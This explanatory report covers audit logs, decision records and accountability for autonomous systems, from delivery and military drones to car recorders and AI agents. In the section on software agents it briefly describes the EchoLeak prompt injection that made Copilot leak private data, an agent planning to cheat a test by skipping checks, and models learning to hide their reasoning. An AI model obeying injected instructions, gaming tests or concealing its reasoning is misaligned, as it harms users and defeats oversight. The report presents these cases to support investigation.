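# Audit Logging and Accountability for Autonomous Systems, Including Cheap Expendable Drones

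## What a record of an autonomous system is, and what accountability asks of it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, some weapons, and software agents that act on a user's behalf. Many write records as they run, and after an accident or an unlawful attack those records may be the only account of what the system sensed, decided and did. Audit logging means making and keeping such records so that other people can check them later. Accountability is the wider arrangement that makes a person or organisation answer for the outcome.

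Records matter more here than for ordinary machines because engineers cannot fully predict how an autonomous system will behave. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes assuring such systems as an unresolved problem, citing unpredictable surroundings and components whose inner workings developers cannot inspect. In one of its case studies, on a robotic arm for catching space debris, experiments showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. A record of real operation is often the first evidence of how a system behaves in untested conditions.

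### The terms, in one example

Suppose a delivery drone is descending to drop a parcel and strikes a person who has walked into the garden. Nobody was steering. The drone's software selected the spot, classified it as clear and continued the descent.

The drone wrote a log as it flew. A log is a time-ordered record that a system automatically writes of its inputs, internal states and actions. This one might hold positions, battery levels, motor commands and camera frames. The most valuable part for this accident would be the decision record, which is the log entry for one consequential choice. It covers what the system perceived, which options it had, what it chose and under whose authority. A log may not contain a decision record, so a drone can store thousands of positions without recording whether its software ever classified the shape below it as a person.

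An audit trail combines logs with the human and organisational records that investigators need to trace an outcome back to its causes, such as the order for the flight, the approval of the route and the software version on board. Official computing definitions are narrower. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct the activities leading to an event, and an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. On an office network the two are nearly the same, but with drones the difference can decide a case. In a preliminary report on an accident at a drone light show, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) relays what the operator found in its aircraft logs. The show's position was 7 degrees out of line, which put the virtual boundary fence too close to the audience, and the fence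 was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. Investigators can read the 5-metre setting from a log, but they need the company's standard to know that it was a mistake.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation or a minister's resignation. In the garden accident, the actor might be the delivery company and the forum a court or an aviation regulator. The drone cannot be the actor, because Bovens limits that role to individuals and organisations. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A company that published every flight log on its website would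 be transparent, but it would not be accountable in his sense unless a particular body could question it about them.

### Three uses of the same record

Safety investigators, courts and the operator's own managers may all want the drone's log, for different reasons.

Investigators want to learn the cause of an accident so that they can prevent another. Aviation has kept this purpose separate from blame for decades. *Annex 13* (2024), the accident investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reduces the work to three questions: what happened, why, and what has to change. It also explains that safety teams usually keep what they collect out of disciplinary proceedings, because staff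 who fear punishment stop reporting openly. Airlines and hospitals run hundreds or thousands of small internal investigations a year, many of them into near misses.

A court asks who owed what to whom. In *Audita*, a proposal for auditing groups of robots and software agents, Du and Chen (2026) observe that after an accident the machine's vendor, the algorithm's provider, the site operator, the insurer and the regulator all have reason to blame one another. They set out their own findings under the four headings of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. The headings matter because a party can breach a duty without causing the harm. The delivery company may have breached a duty by skipping a camera inspection, but if the camera worked perfectly, the omission did not cause the collision.

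Log data from a safety investigation can still be used in a liability suit. Under eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, part of the US federal regulations, no part of a safety board report that determines an accident's probable cause may serve as evidence in a suit for damages. That rule does not cover the investigators' factual reports, including any log data in them.

The third use is routine monitoring: operators can read records to check that their aircraft keep to the rules, even when there has been no accident. UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, a rule of the British aviation regulator, requires operators of aeroplanes above 27,000 kg to run a monitoring programme that is non-punitive and protects the sources of the data. The regulator's guidance, UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, describes a search for "exceedances", which are departures from flight manual limits,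 standard procedures or good airmanship. The programme must cover every aircraft within the rule, not just a sample. A drone operator that worked this way might discover that its drones had descended too close to people a dozen times, before one hit somebody.

These uses can happen at the same time. In November 2026 an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a residential garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). According to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*, two federal bodies are investigating: the NTSB, which looks for the cause, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the rules for flying.

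### From an event to an answerable person

Whatever the purpose, a record is useful only at the end of a chain of six links.

1. The system records the event. If the drone in the garden saved nothing but its position, nobody can recover later what its camera detected.
2. The record survives. In October 2025 an Amazon delivery drone hit a mobile crane near Tolleson, Arizona. The track that the NTSB (2025) describes gives times, headings and altitudes up to 0949:03, when the drone was about 200 feet above the ground, and then stops about 150 feet short of the crane. An investigator would most want the part that is missing.
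3. Someone with a reason to examine the record obtains it. Winfield and colleagues warn that the family of a person whom a home robot had failed would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong.
4. Whoever relies on the record shows that it is authentic. Developers usually build logs for debugging, and as Du and Chen point out, such logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. Once money or guilt is at stake, the losing side can contest every line.
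5. Someone competent interprets it, together with the other evidence.
6. A person or body answers for the result. In court that may mean paying damages. In a safety investigation it means that the maker or operator has to respond to the recommendations.

It is easy to underrate how much interpretation a log needs. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot does not call for help. The robot's recorder has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot intermittently lost its connection to the home's communication hub over the previous 24 hours and kept asking aloud for help with the connection. Data from the camera and other navigation sensors also looks wrong, and the log doesn't contain a reason. The investigators learn the likely reason from an interview, which reveals that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant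 every week, as the housing complex required. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm, and their first recommendation is a backup communication system. With the log alone, they would probably have replaced the faulty sensors, and the weekly cleaning would have damaged the new ones too.

If any one of the six links fails, the record may be useless however strong the others are. For example, the memory card may have burned, or it may be intact but held by a company that nobody can compel to hand it over. If, for illustration, each link held 90% of the time and failed independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Other evidence can sometimes fill a gap, including witnesses, wreckage and telemetry, the data that a vehicle sends by radio while it operates. But when an autonomous system crashes, there is no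 pilot to interview, so investigators have less other evidence to use.

### Where the idea came from

The model for these records is the aircraft flight recorder. David Warren, a fuel chemist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratory, was helping to investigate the 1953 and 1954 crashes of four de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners. He had seen a miniature wire recorder at a trade fair and wondered whether a similar device could preserve what pilots said before a crash, according to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*. eMelbourne's *Black Box Flight Recorder* dates his written proposal to 1954. His prototype kept the last four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings, recording over the oldest material. Others had already tried to record flight data. Guinness World Records' *First black box aircraft data recorder* credits Warren with the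 first combined voice and data recorder for civilian aircraft that was meant specifically for accident investigation.

Australian officials saw little use for the recorder, and the pilots' federation objected that no plane would take off "with Big Brother listening". The British became interested after a visiting official saw a demonstration in 1958. In 1960 a Fokker Friendship airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing everyone aboard. The inquiry judge strongly recommended recorders for all airliners, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *David Warren*, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory. But the airlines bought their recorders from an American firm, and Museums Victoria describes them as prone to failure in a crash.

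Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka applied the idea to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, and argued that the record would help to discover why an accident happened and to establish responsibility for it. Aviation keeps these two purposes apart. In a blog post of the same title, Winfield (2017) wanted the device fitted as standard to all robots. A footnote in the 2020 framework explains that the box is called ethical because it would be unethical not to have one. The framework also adds the high-level decisions of the robot's own software to what should be recorded. Since a robot has no crew, these decisions take the place of the crew's reasoning, some of which the voice recorder captures on an airliner.

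Later work made the proposal more concrete. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard under which the recorder can be a separate device or a software module. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it using both the recorder's data and witness testimony.

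### Vehicles that their users can afford to lose

A conventional flight recorder makes sense when the machine is worth far more than the recorder and someone will recover the wreck. Many military drones meet neither condition. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024), a report for the US Defense Department's information centre on defence systems, distinguishes two kinds. An attritable platform is an unmanned vehicle that its users intend to recover and fly again, but that is cheap enough for a commander to accept losing it. An expendable platform is one that its users expect to lose on its mission, such as a one-way attack drone. The US Air Force distinguishes the two by number of uses, with one for an expendable aircraft and between 1 and 100 for an attritable one.

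The unit prices Milonas and colleagues collected date from September 2024 and are more useful for comparing orders of magnitude than for budgeting.

| Aircraft | What it is | Unit price in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2D (RQ-28A) | Small quadcopter for short-range reconnaissance | From about $39,800 |
| AeroVironment Switchblade 600 | One-way attack drone with an anti-armour warhead, launched from a tube | About $100,000 |
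| Boeing MQ-28A Ghost Bat | Large reusable drone, 38 feet long, that flies alongside crewed aircraft | $2 million to $3 million |

Price alone does not determine whether a drone is attritable or expendable. The report gives the Pentagon's price range for attritable aircraft as $2 million to $20 million but counts the $39,800 Skydio as attritable, which makes sense only if the upper figure is a ceiling and the lower one is ignored. US legislation described in the report would cap the price of an expendable drone flying alongside crewed aircraft at $3 million, about thirty times the price of a Switchblade 600. For record-keeping, whether the vehicle is likely to return matters more than its price. A hypothetical $4,000 recorder would cost $40 per mission on an aircraft that flew a hundred times. On a Switchblade 600, it would add 4% to the price of a single flight, and a successful strike would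 destroy it.

A recorder can also expose secrets. The earliest official US use of "attritable" that the report cites is in a 1999 Pentagon test report on the Predator drone, which set a price limit of $3.5 million and mentioned that losing the aircraft over enemy territory would not compromise sensitive technology. A recorder full of sensor images, mission orders and software settings works against that second condition, because whoever finds the wreck may find the recorder too.

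## What has to be recorded

A recorder on a cheap drone costs money and may expose secrets, so the designer has to know which entries an investigator would need most. That depends on how the machine turns sensor readings into movement. Most autonomous vehicles sense their surroundings, identify objects, predict how those objects will move, plan an action and carry it out, all under instructions that people gave earlier. Faults at different stages can cause the same collision.

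### From the sensor to the motor

In the earlier example of the delivery drone that struck a person in a garden, raw sensor data, such as camera frames and distance readings, would show whether the person was visible at all. The lens may have been dirty, or low sun may have washed out the picture. If the drone kept no frames, an investigator cannot tell whether the camera failed to capture the person or the software misread a good image. Sensor health entries help a little and take up almost no space. ArduPilot, free autopilot software for drones and other vehicles, logs whether each compass and barometer is healthy and counts each gyroscope's errors, according to its *Onboard Message Log Messages*.

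Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class such as "person" or "table", a position and a confidence score. An investigator with only the camera frames can see a woman on the lawn but cannot tell whether the software detected her.

Suppose it did detect her, standing on the patio four metres away, and predicted that she would stay there, but she then walked towards the parcel. If the log contains the prediction, the investigator can see that it was wrong. Otherwise, the log shows a correct detection followed by a descent onto a person, and the investigator will probably blame the planning software.

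A planning record lists the available options and how they differed, so it shows whether there was a safer choice. ArduPilot's log records part of this. When its Bendy Ruler avoidance method steers around an obstacle, the log stores the chosen heading and the margin in metres between that path and the obstacle. It does not store the margins on the other headings, so it can't show whether the drone could have kept further away.

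A machine can also fail to carry out a correct plan. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* describes log entries that record the roll, pitch and yaw the autopilot aimed for alongside the values the aircraft reached. If the garden drone's log shows an order to climb while the drone kept sinking, the investigator will look at the motors, the battery and the wind. If the log held only the actual movement, the same descent would look like a decision. Many robots also have a separate safety check that can block or change what the planning software proposes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robot safety, therefore recommends logging the proposed action, the executed action and the authorisation decision.

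For the people involved, the survey recommends recording who or what had control, when control changed, what information supported the transfer and whether the recipient took over. The last of these is easy to leave out. If the drone sent its supervisor a request for help ten seconds before the collision, the log should also show whether the supervisor responded. Otherwise a company can point to the request as proof that a human was in charge, even though the supervisor may have been watching thirty other drones.

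### A decision record, field by field

A decision record contains the essential information from these stages for one choice. The table shows an example with ten fields for the garden drone's choice to continue its descent. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and clock source | 14:32:07.4 UTC, from GPS |
| Position | 6 m above the lawn, accurate to within 1 m |
| Sensor summary | Camera working, glare over 12% of the image; distance sensor working |
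| Detected objects, with confidence | Table, 0.91. Moving object 2 m from the drop point: animal 0.44, person 0.38 |
| Options rejected | Hover for 10 seconds and look again: would use the battery reserve. Return with the parcel: lower score |
| Chosen action | Continue descent at 1 m/s |
| Active limits | Stay 3 m from any object classed as a person at 0.50 or above; keep 25% of the battery in reserve |
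| Software and model version | Flight software 4.2.1; detection model of 3 September 2026 |
| Last human instruction | Dispatcher approved the route at 14:05 |
| Authorising person | Flight supervisor, staff number 2271 |

From these few lines, an investigator can tell that the drone detected the person. Its software scored "person" at 0.38, below the 0.50 needed to activate the three-metre limit, so the descent broke no rule in force. The software rejected a ten-second hover, which might have identified the object, because the battery was low. The inquiry can now question whoever set the threshold at 0.50 and whoever sent the drone out with so little charge. If the record lacked the "active limits" field, the drone would seem to have broken its own safety rule, and if it lacked the detected objects, the camera would seem to have missed the person.

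Recording the time is harder than it looks, because a timestamp is of little use unless the reader knows which clock produced it. ArduPilot stamps its entries in microseconds since the autopilot started up and logs GPS time separately. PX4, another open-source autopilot, names its log folders by date when it has a valid time and numbers them when it does not, according to PX4's *Logging*. Suppose a neighbour's doorbell camera filmed the person stepping onto the lawn. If the camera's clock and the drone's differ by two seconds, the investigator cannot tell whether the person was already there when the software chose to descend or arrived when the drone was two metres lower.

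The confidence score can also be misread. A score of 0.38 is a number on the model's own scale, not a 38% chance that a person was there. How often objects with that score turn out to be people depends on the model and on conditions such as glare. Investigators can only find out by testing the same model, so the record needs its exact version. PX4's *ULog File Format* describes a log that opens with information such as the hardware and software versions, a unique identifier for the vehicle, and the vehicle's settings at that moment. The autopilot then adds an entry whenever a setting changes. Such a log would show a wrong fence setting, like the one in the drone show accident, but not who entered it.

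Some systems have no rejected options to record. If a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, it may never compare "hover" with "descend", and any entry in that field would be an explanation constructed afterwards. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is realistic for a component that applies explicit rules, but a neural network's internal states are numbers that an investigator cannot simply read as reasons. For such a system, the most useful entries are the complete input, the output and the model version. The 2017 paper left open what data to record, how often and over what period.

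Of all the fields, technical logs are most likely to lack the authorising person. ArduPilot stores the system and component that sent each command. That may lead an investigator to a particular ground station, but the name of the person at the keyboard has to come from login records or a shift roster. Someone else, who never used the ground station, may have approved the flight. The decision record therefore depends on the wider audit trail for the authorising person's name, unless the operator adds it to the log before take-off.

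### What existing formats keep

A car's event data recorder keeps a short record of data such as speed and braking around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule of the US road safety agency, extends the recording period before the crash from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or from 10 readings of each measurement to about 200. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between readings at the old rate and 1.4 metres at the new one, so the new rate may show whether the car braked before a crossing or on it. Manufacturers do not have to comply yet. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets a four-year phase-in beginning on 1 September 2028.

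A record of speed and braking helps explain what a human driver did, but not why a computer braked late or whether the computer was driving at all. Regulators have therefore defined another recording system for automated cars, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Under one version of the definition, reproduced in Law Insider's *Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) definition*, the system's aim is to make clear "who was requested to drive" and "who was actually driving". These can differ during a handover. If the car asks a sleeping driver to take the wheel, the human is the requested driver but the software is still driving. A crash in those few seconds raises different questions from one in which the driver had taken over and steered badly.

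The UN working group on these recorders had a wider aim. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by its co-chair, described a function that would help establish the cause of any crash as well as the status of the driving system and the driver. The group's later guidance reflects both aims. It recommends time-stamped entries whenever the automated system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for or falls back on an emergency response. It also recommends continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision or other trigger, according to a summary in *DSSAD guidance document*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations.

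A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). During drafting, the working group agreed to an amendment requiring images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Images alone would not show whether the software detected a pedestrian. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an earlier recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, sets a minimum list of data elements for events that cross its trigger threshold.

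Open-source autopilots record flight in far more detail than a car's crash recorder records driving, but they record the aircraft's mechanics better than its choices. ArduPilot's closest equivalent to a decision record is the entry it logs when the aircraft changes flight mode, for instance from following a route to returning home. Each entry includes one of more than 50 reason codes, such as an operator's command, a lost radio link, a low battery, a breached fence or the avoidance of an obstacle. An investigator can tell whether a drone turned back because its pilot ordered it to or because it lost contact. The entry doesn't list alternatives or detected objects. On many drones, a separate onboard computer handles object detection, and its results reach the flight log only if a developer arranges it. PX4 allows this by letting developers add their own data to the log.

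The ethical black box is designed to record a robot's decisions. In the draft specification that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022, the recorder holds one record about the robot, one about the recorder's own contents and many about operation. An operational record can include a decision code and a reason in plain text. In the draft's example, code 0020 has the reason "obstacle detected" and a comment that the robot is turning left to avoid something on its right. Manufacturers or operators choose the codes, so an investigator needs their list to interpret them. The table compares the draft with ArduPilot's log.

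| What an investigator wants | ArduPilot flight log | Draft ethical black box |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time since start-up, with GPS time in separate entries | Date and time to the millisecond, plus the robot's own clock |
| Software version | At the top of the log | Recorder's version required, robot's version optional |
| Movement ordered and movement achieved | Both | Both, optional |
| Decision and reason | Reason code for each change of flight mode | Code and text, optional |
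| Human instruction | The command and the system that sent it | Text of the user's command, optional |
| Responsible person | No name | Name and contact details, required |

The draft's main weakness is that it requires only housekeeping items, such as the clock time and an error-checking code, and makes every operational field optional. A recorder could therefore comply without storing anything about what the robot did. The named person is a real advance on the autopilots, but that entry describes the robot as a whole and does not identify who authorised a particular action.

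The suggested recording rates, every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and every ten seconds for camera images, also suit slow machines. A drone descending from six metres at one metre a second would produce about three motor readings and possibly no image. The paper presents the specification as a first draft for comment, so later versions could close these gaps.

The paper's rule that data may flow from the robot to the recorder but never back is worth copying, because it stops the recorder from affecting the robot's behaviour. A footnote acknowledges that the rule conflicts with another aim. Winfield and colleagues would like the robot to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", which would require it to read its own recorder.

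### Software agents

An agent built on a language model takes in text, calls tools such as a browser or a payment service, and produces more text. Although it has no camera or motors, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort its errors into stages much like those of a drone's operation: failures to observe something, to understand it, to decide well and to carry out the decision. They want investigators looking for the cause of an incident to have activity logs, documentation of the system and records of the tools.

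An activity log records the inputs and outputs of the language model and every other component of the agent. Much of an agent is ordinary code, known as scaffolding, which assembles the model's prompts and passes its requests to tools. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. If the log contained only the model's answers, the failure would look like poor programming by the model. The scaffolding's log would show that some of the messages never arrived.

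The model's complete input matters because any part of it can change what the agent does. Besides what the user typed, it includes the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and whatever the agent has fetched, such as web pages, emails and the results of earlier tool calls.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, allowed an attacker to send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without any action by the user. A log of only the user's requests and Copilot's answers would have omitted the email containing the instructions that caused Copilot to reveal the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories omit the details needed to explain why Copilot complied, so Ezell and colleagues could only list possibilities: the scaffolding failed to filter the email, and the model either mistook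 the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. These failures call for different repairs. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, observe that operators rarely save the complete assembled input, which exists only briefly while the model runs. They imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Plausible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's database, an injected instruction, a model update and a weak check on transactions. If the firm had saved the input, an investigator could search it for the corrupted document or the injected instruction.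 Poisoned training data would not show up in the input, and the firm would need the model's developer to look for it.

The documentation should identify the exact version of the model and the rest of the system, along with run-time settings such as the random seed, a number that fixes otherwise random choices in the model's output. It should also include a log of changes. Ezell and colleagues recount how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. The company suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. An outsider could hardly have formed that hypothesis without a list of the changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that a provider can update a model without telling its customers, so a later test may examine a different model from the one that caused the harm.

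Tool records cover what happened outside the model. For a shopping agent, they would include the contents of the basket before, during and after the agent's actions, any error messages, and whose login the agent used. Even a full activity log can omit such details. For example, if an agent works through screenshots of a browser, the screenshots may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

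Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be very useful as a record of their decisions. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in a test by skipping some of the checks on its code. But they also cite research in which the written reasoning did not match the process that produced the answer, and other research in which developers penalised a model for bad reasoning and it learned to hide the behaviour. Investigators should keep the reasoning and check it against the inputs and actions.

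### Choosing what to keep

Few machines can keep everything, so designers must choose when to record and what to overwrite. The simplest approach is continuous recording. By default, PX4 starts a new log each time the operator arms the motors and stops when they are disarmed. ArduPilot also starts at the first arming unless the user changes a setting. These defaults capture the flight but not what happens before or after it. If a technician changes a setting on the workbench before the flight, the log will show the new value but not the change itself. The log will also have ended once the drone has landed and switched off its motors, even if a person is lying injured beside it.

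Continuous recording eventually fills the memory. A ring buffer handles this by overwriting the oldest data, so the most recent data is always available. The ethical black box uses a ring buffer with a fixed number of operational records. With 1,800 records, written one every two seconds, it would hold an hour of data. PX4 instead deletes whole log files, oldest first, and at its default logging rate an 8 GB card keeps roughly the last 33 hours of flight.

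Some small drones running ArduPilot have autopilot boards with no memory card, so they store logs on a built-in chip of typically 16 MB. When the chip is full, new data replaces the oldest log file, but if there is only one file, logging stops. If a long flight began with an empty chip and filled it, the log would include the take-off but not a later crash.

Logs can also have gaps in the middle. Most of the memory cards that PX4's developers tested pause several times a minute for hundreds of milliseconds, and the autopilot drops some data if too much arrives during a pause. PX4 records the length of each gap, and ArduPilot counts the entries it failed to write. These records are useful because a gap of unknown length can look like a period in which nothing happened. ArduPilot also lets a pilot pause the logging of routine data with a switch on the radio controller, which saves space on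 boards with little memory. It still logs warnings, events and mode changes.

Triggered recording saves the most space. The machine holds recent data in a ring buffer, and when an event such as a crash triggers it, it stores the data from just before and after. Events that don't set off the trigger go unrecorded. Suppose a car's recorder is triggered by a sudden speed loss of 8 km/h. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1.4 km/h, so the recorder would store no data on a collision that may have killed someone. This problem is relevant to the new UN rules on automated driving, which, according to GlobalAutoRegs, use crash recorders' triggers in defining their reporting thresholds.

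A trigger that relies on the machine's own perception has a worse flaw, since the fault that causes the harm can also prevent the recording. If the garden drone's software never detects the person, nothing triggers it to store a collision. ArduPilot has codes for a crash into the ground and for loss of control, but neither applies to a drone that strikes someone, stays level and flies home, so its log may show an ordinary delivery. The care robot's recorder in Winfield's fictional case missed the fall in the same way, and EchoLeak could have extracted data from an account without anyone noticing.

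More sensitive triggers help with part of this. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact and human corrections, along with "unsafe successes", in which the robot completes its task dangerously. An unexplained jolt during a descent would be worth storing even if the software detected nobody. When a harm leaves no trace in the machine's signals, the trigger has to come from outside. A complaint from the injured person could prompt the operator to copy the buffer before the drone overwrites it, but with a one-hour buffer the complaint would have to come quickly.

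A sensible compromise is to log every decision, since each record takes up only a few lines, and to save bulky data such as images only when a trigger fires. The operator of the garden drone would then still have the entry that scored a moving object as 0.38 "person", even if the images were gone. Keeping images from a random sample of uneventful flights could also help the operator find harms that no trigger caught.

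## Storage, bandwidth, power and price

An operator can log every decision but only some images because an image is far larger than a decision record. The table covers one 20-minute flight, or 1,200 seconds, at four levels of detail. The last column gives the time to send each record over a slow radio link of 10 kilobits a second.

| What the drone records | Arithmetic in bytes | Size | Time to send |
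|---|---|---|---|
| 50 decision records of 200 bytes | 50 × 200 | 10 kB | 8 seconds |
| 100 four-byte variables, 50 times a second | 100 × 4 × 50 × 1,200 | 24 MB | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Video compressed to 5 Mbit/s | 5,000,000 ÷ 8 × 1,200 | 750 MB | About 7 days |
| Uncompressed colour video, 1920 by 1080 pixels, 30 frames a second | 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 × 1,200 | About 224 GB | About 5.7 years |

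Recording decisions takes far less storage than recording sensor data. The figure of 200 bytes per record is for a drone that stores codes and numbers. A record written in words, like the ten-field example for the garden drone, might take 800 bytes, but sending 50 of them would still take only about half a minute of radio time. The estimate in the second row is modest, since PX4's default logging fills an 8 GB card in roughly 33 hours, which is about 81 MB per 20 minutes.

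### What fits through a radio link

One 200-byte record takes 0.16 seconds to send at 10 kilobits a second. A drone could therefore transmit its decision to continue a descent well before it hit anyone, and the record would survive even if the drone were destroyed. But the 100 variables produce 160 kilobits a second, 16 times what the link can carry.

Many drones have faster links. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues) gives 0.25 to 5 Mbit/s as typical for long-range transmitters. Even the slowest of these could carry the variables, but one compressed video stream would use all the capacity of the fastest.

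Some drones keep training their image-recognition model during the flight, so the copy at the ground station goes out of date. Keeping that copy current is harder than sending a flight log. In the paper's example, a military drone learns to follow enemy tanks, and the enemy paints a marking on the tanks until the model relies on it. When the enemy removes the marking, the drone loses its target and hovers until someone shoots it down or captures it. Investigators at the base have only the old model, which still works perfectly.

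The available links are too slow to carry the whole updated model. In the network that Huang and colleagues used, a single layer can take up 5.53 MB. Sending that layer once a second would take about 44 Mbit/s, nearly nine times the capacity of the fastest link. Their system therefore ranks groups of artificial neurons by how much they contribute to the model's answers and sends only the top few. It also sends motor data only when the values change noticeably. In tests on 48 simulated crashes, 5% of the neuron groups were enough to detect the tampering, and the system correctly traced 46 of the crashes to the model. A tampered model caused all 48, so the tests did not measure how often the method would blame a sound model. Huang and colleagues also assumed that nobody jammed the link, which is an optimistic assumption in wartime.

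The system's way of sharing bandwidth could leave other kinds of accident poorly recorded. It weights each software module by its number of connections. The busiest module has 92 connections and a weight of 1, while the battery module has two and a weight of about 0.02. The system sends data more often from a module whose readings are changing fast, but a battery that failed slowly might still leave very little evidence.

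### Processor time and missed deadlines

Writing a log also takes processor time on the computer that keeps the aircraft in the air. A quadcopter is unstable without constant correction. ArduPilot's main control loop can run 400 times a second, which leaves 2,500 microseconds to read the sensors and adjust the motors in each cycle. If logging delays a cycle, the motors get their correction late.

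*Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) tested Linux Audit on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, running ArduPilot with a board of real sensors attached. Linux Audit is a standard tool that writes an entry whenever a program asks the operating system to do something, such as read a file, and security investigators use these entries to trace an intruder's steps. The tool kept a complete log when ArduPilot ran at 100 loops a second, but lost entries at 200, 300 and 400.

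Entries waited in a buffer until a background program wrote them to storage, and that program ran only when the processor had time to spare. The buffer was nearly full for most of the run, and once it filled, new entries were lost. Bansal and colleagues had already raised the buffer's limit from the usual 8,192 entries to 50,000, and any higher limit crashed the computer. An engineer with this hardware would have to slow the control loop, accept gaps in the log or log less.

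The log was also large, even though it was text. Judging from the savings that Bansal and colleagues report, the standard tool wrote about 925 MB in 250 seconds, even with entries missing. At that rate, a 20-minute flight would produce 4.4 GB, nearly six times the size of the compressed video in the table. The log recorded every routine request by the autopilot, but none of it would explain why a drone chose to descend.

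The autopilot's main loop made the same sequence of 14 requests in 95% of its rounds. Ellipsis, their remedy, learns such sequences in advance and replaces each one with a single log entry, but keeps the full detail whenever the program does anything unexpected. This shrank the log by 740 MB, or 80%, and no entries went missing at any loop rate. A more aggressive version, which also merges consecutive repeats, saved 860 MB, or 93%.

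Ellipsis saves much less processor time than storage. It reduced the average time overhead of auditing by only 7%, and its aggressive version reduced it by 10%, because the computer still has to inspect every request, including those it doesn't log. When Bansal and colleagues forced every match to fail, the overhead was 5% higher than with the standard tool. They warn that neither Ellipsis nor Linux suits machines on which a single missed deadline is unacceptable.

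### Memory, battery and weight

Flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is used in memory cards and on circuit boards. Its first limit is write speed. *Save 35% on the 512GB SanDisk Extreme microSD card* (Horne, 2026) gives the card's top write speed as 170 MB a second, which is too slow for uncompressed video arriving at 187 MB a second. Compressed video needs less than 1 MB a second, but PX4's developers found that most cards pause briefly while writing, so a buffer has to hold the incoming data during those pauses.

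Flash memory also wears out, because each cell survives a limited number of rewrites. Suppose a 64 GB card lasts for 1,000 complete rewrites, or 64 TB in total. A drone that stored 750 MB of video per flight would need about 85,000 flights to wear it out, far more than an expendable drone will ever make. A car with eight such video streams, driven 660 hours a year, would write about 12 TB a year and reach the limit in a little over five years, so wear is a problem for vehicles that stay in service that long.

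On a small multicopter, a recorder's weight matters more than the electrical power it uses. Suppose a 1.5 kg drone uses 150 watts to hover and can fly for 20 minutes. A recorder and video encoder that drew 3 watts would shorten the flight by about 24 seconds. But the power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so adding a 300-gram protected recorder would cut the flight to about 15 minutes. A microSD card, by comparison, weighs less than a gram. Power use would matter more on a slow ground or sea vehicle that ran on 10 watts, where the 3-watt equipment would reduce the running time by almost a quarter, while an extra 300 grams might hardly matter.

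### Engineers and readers

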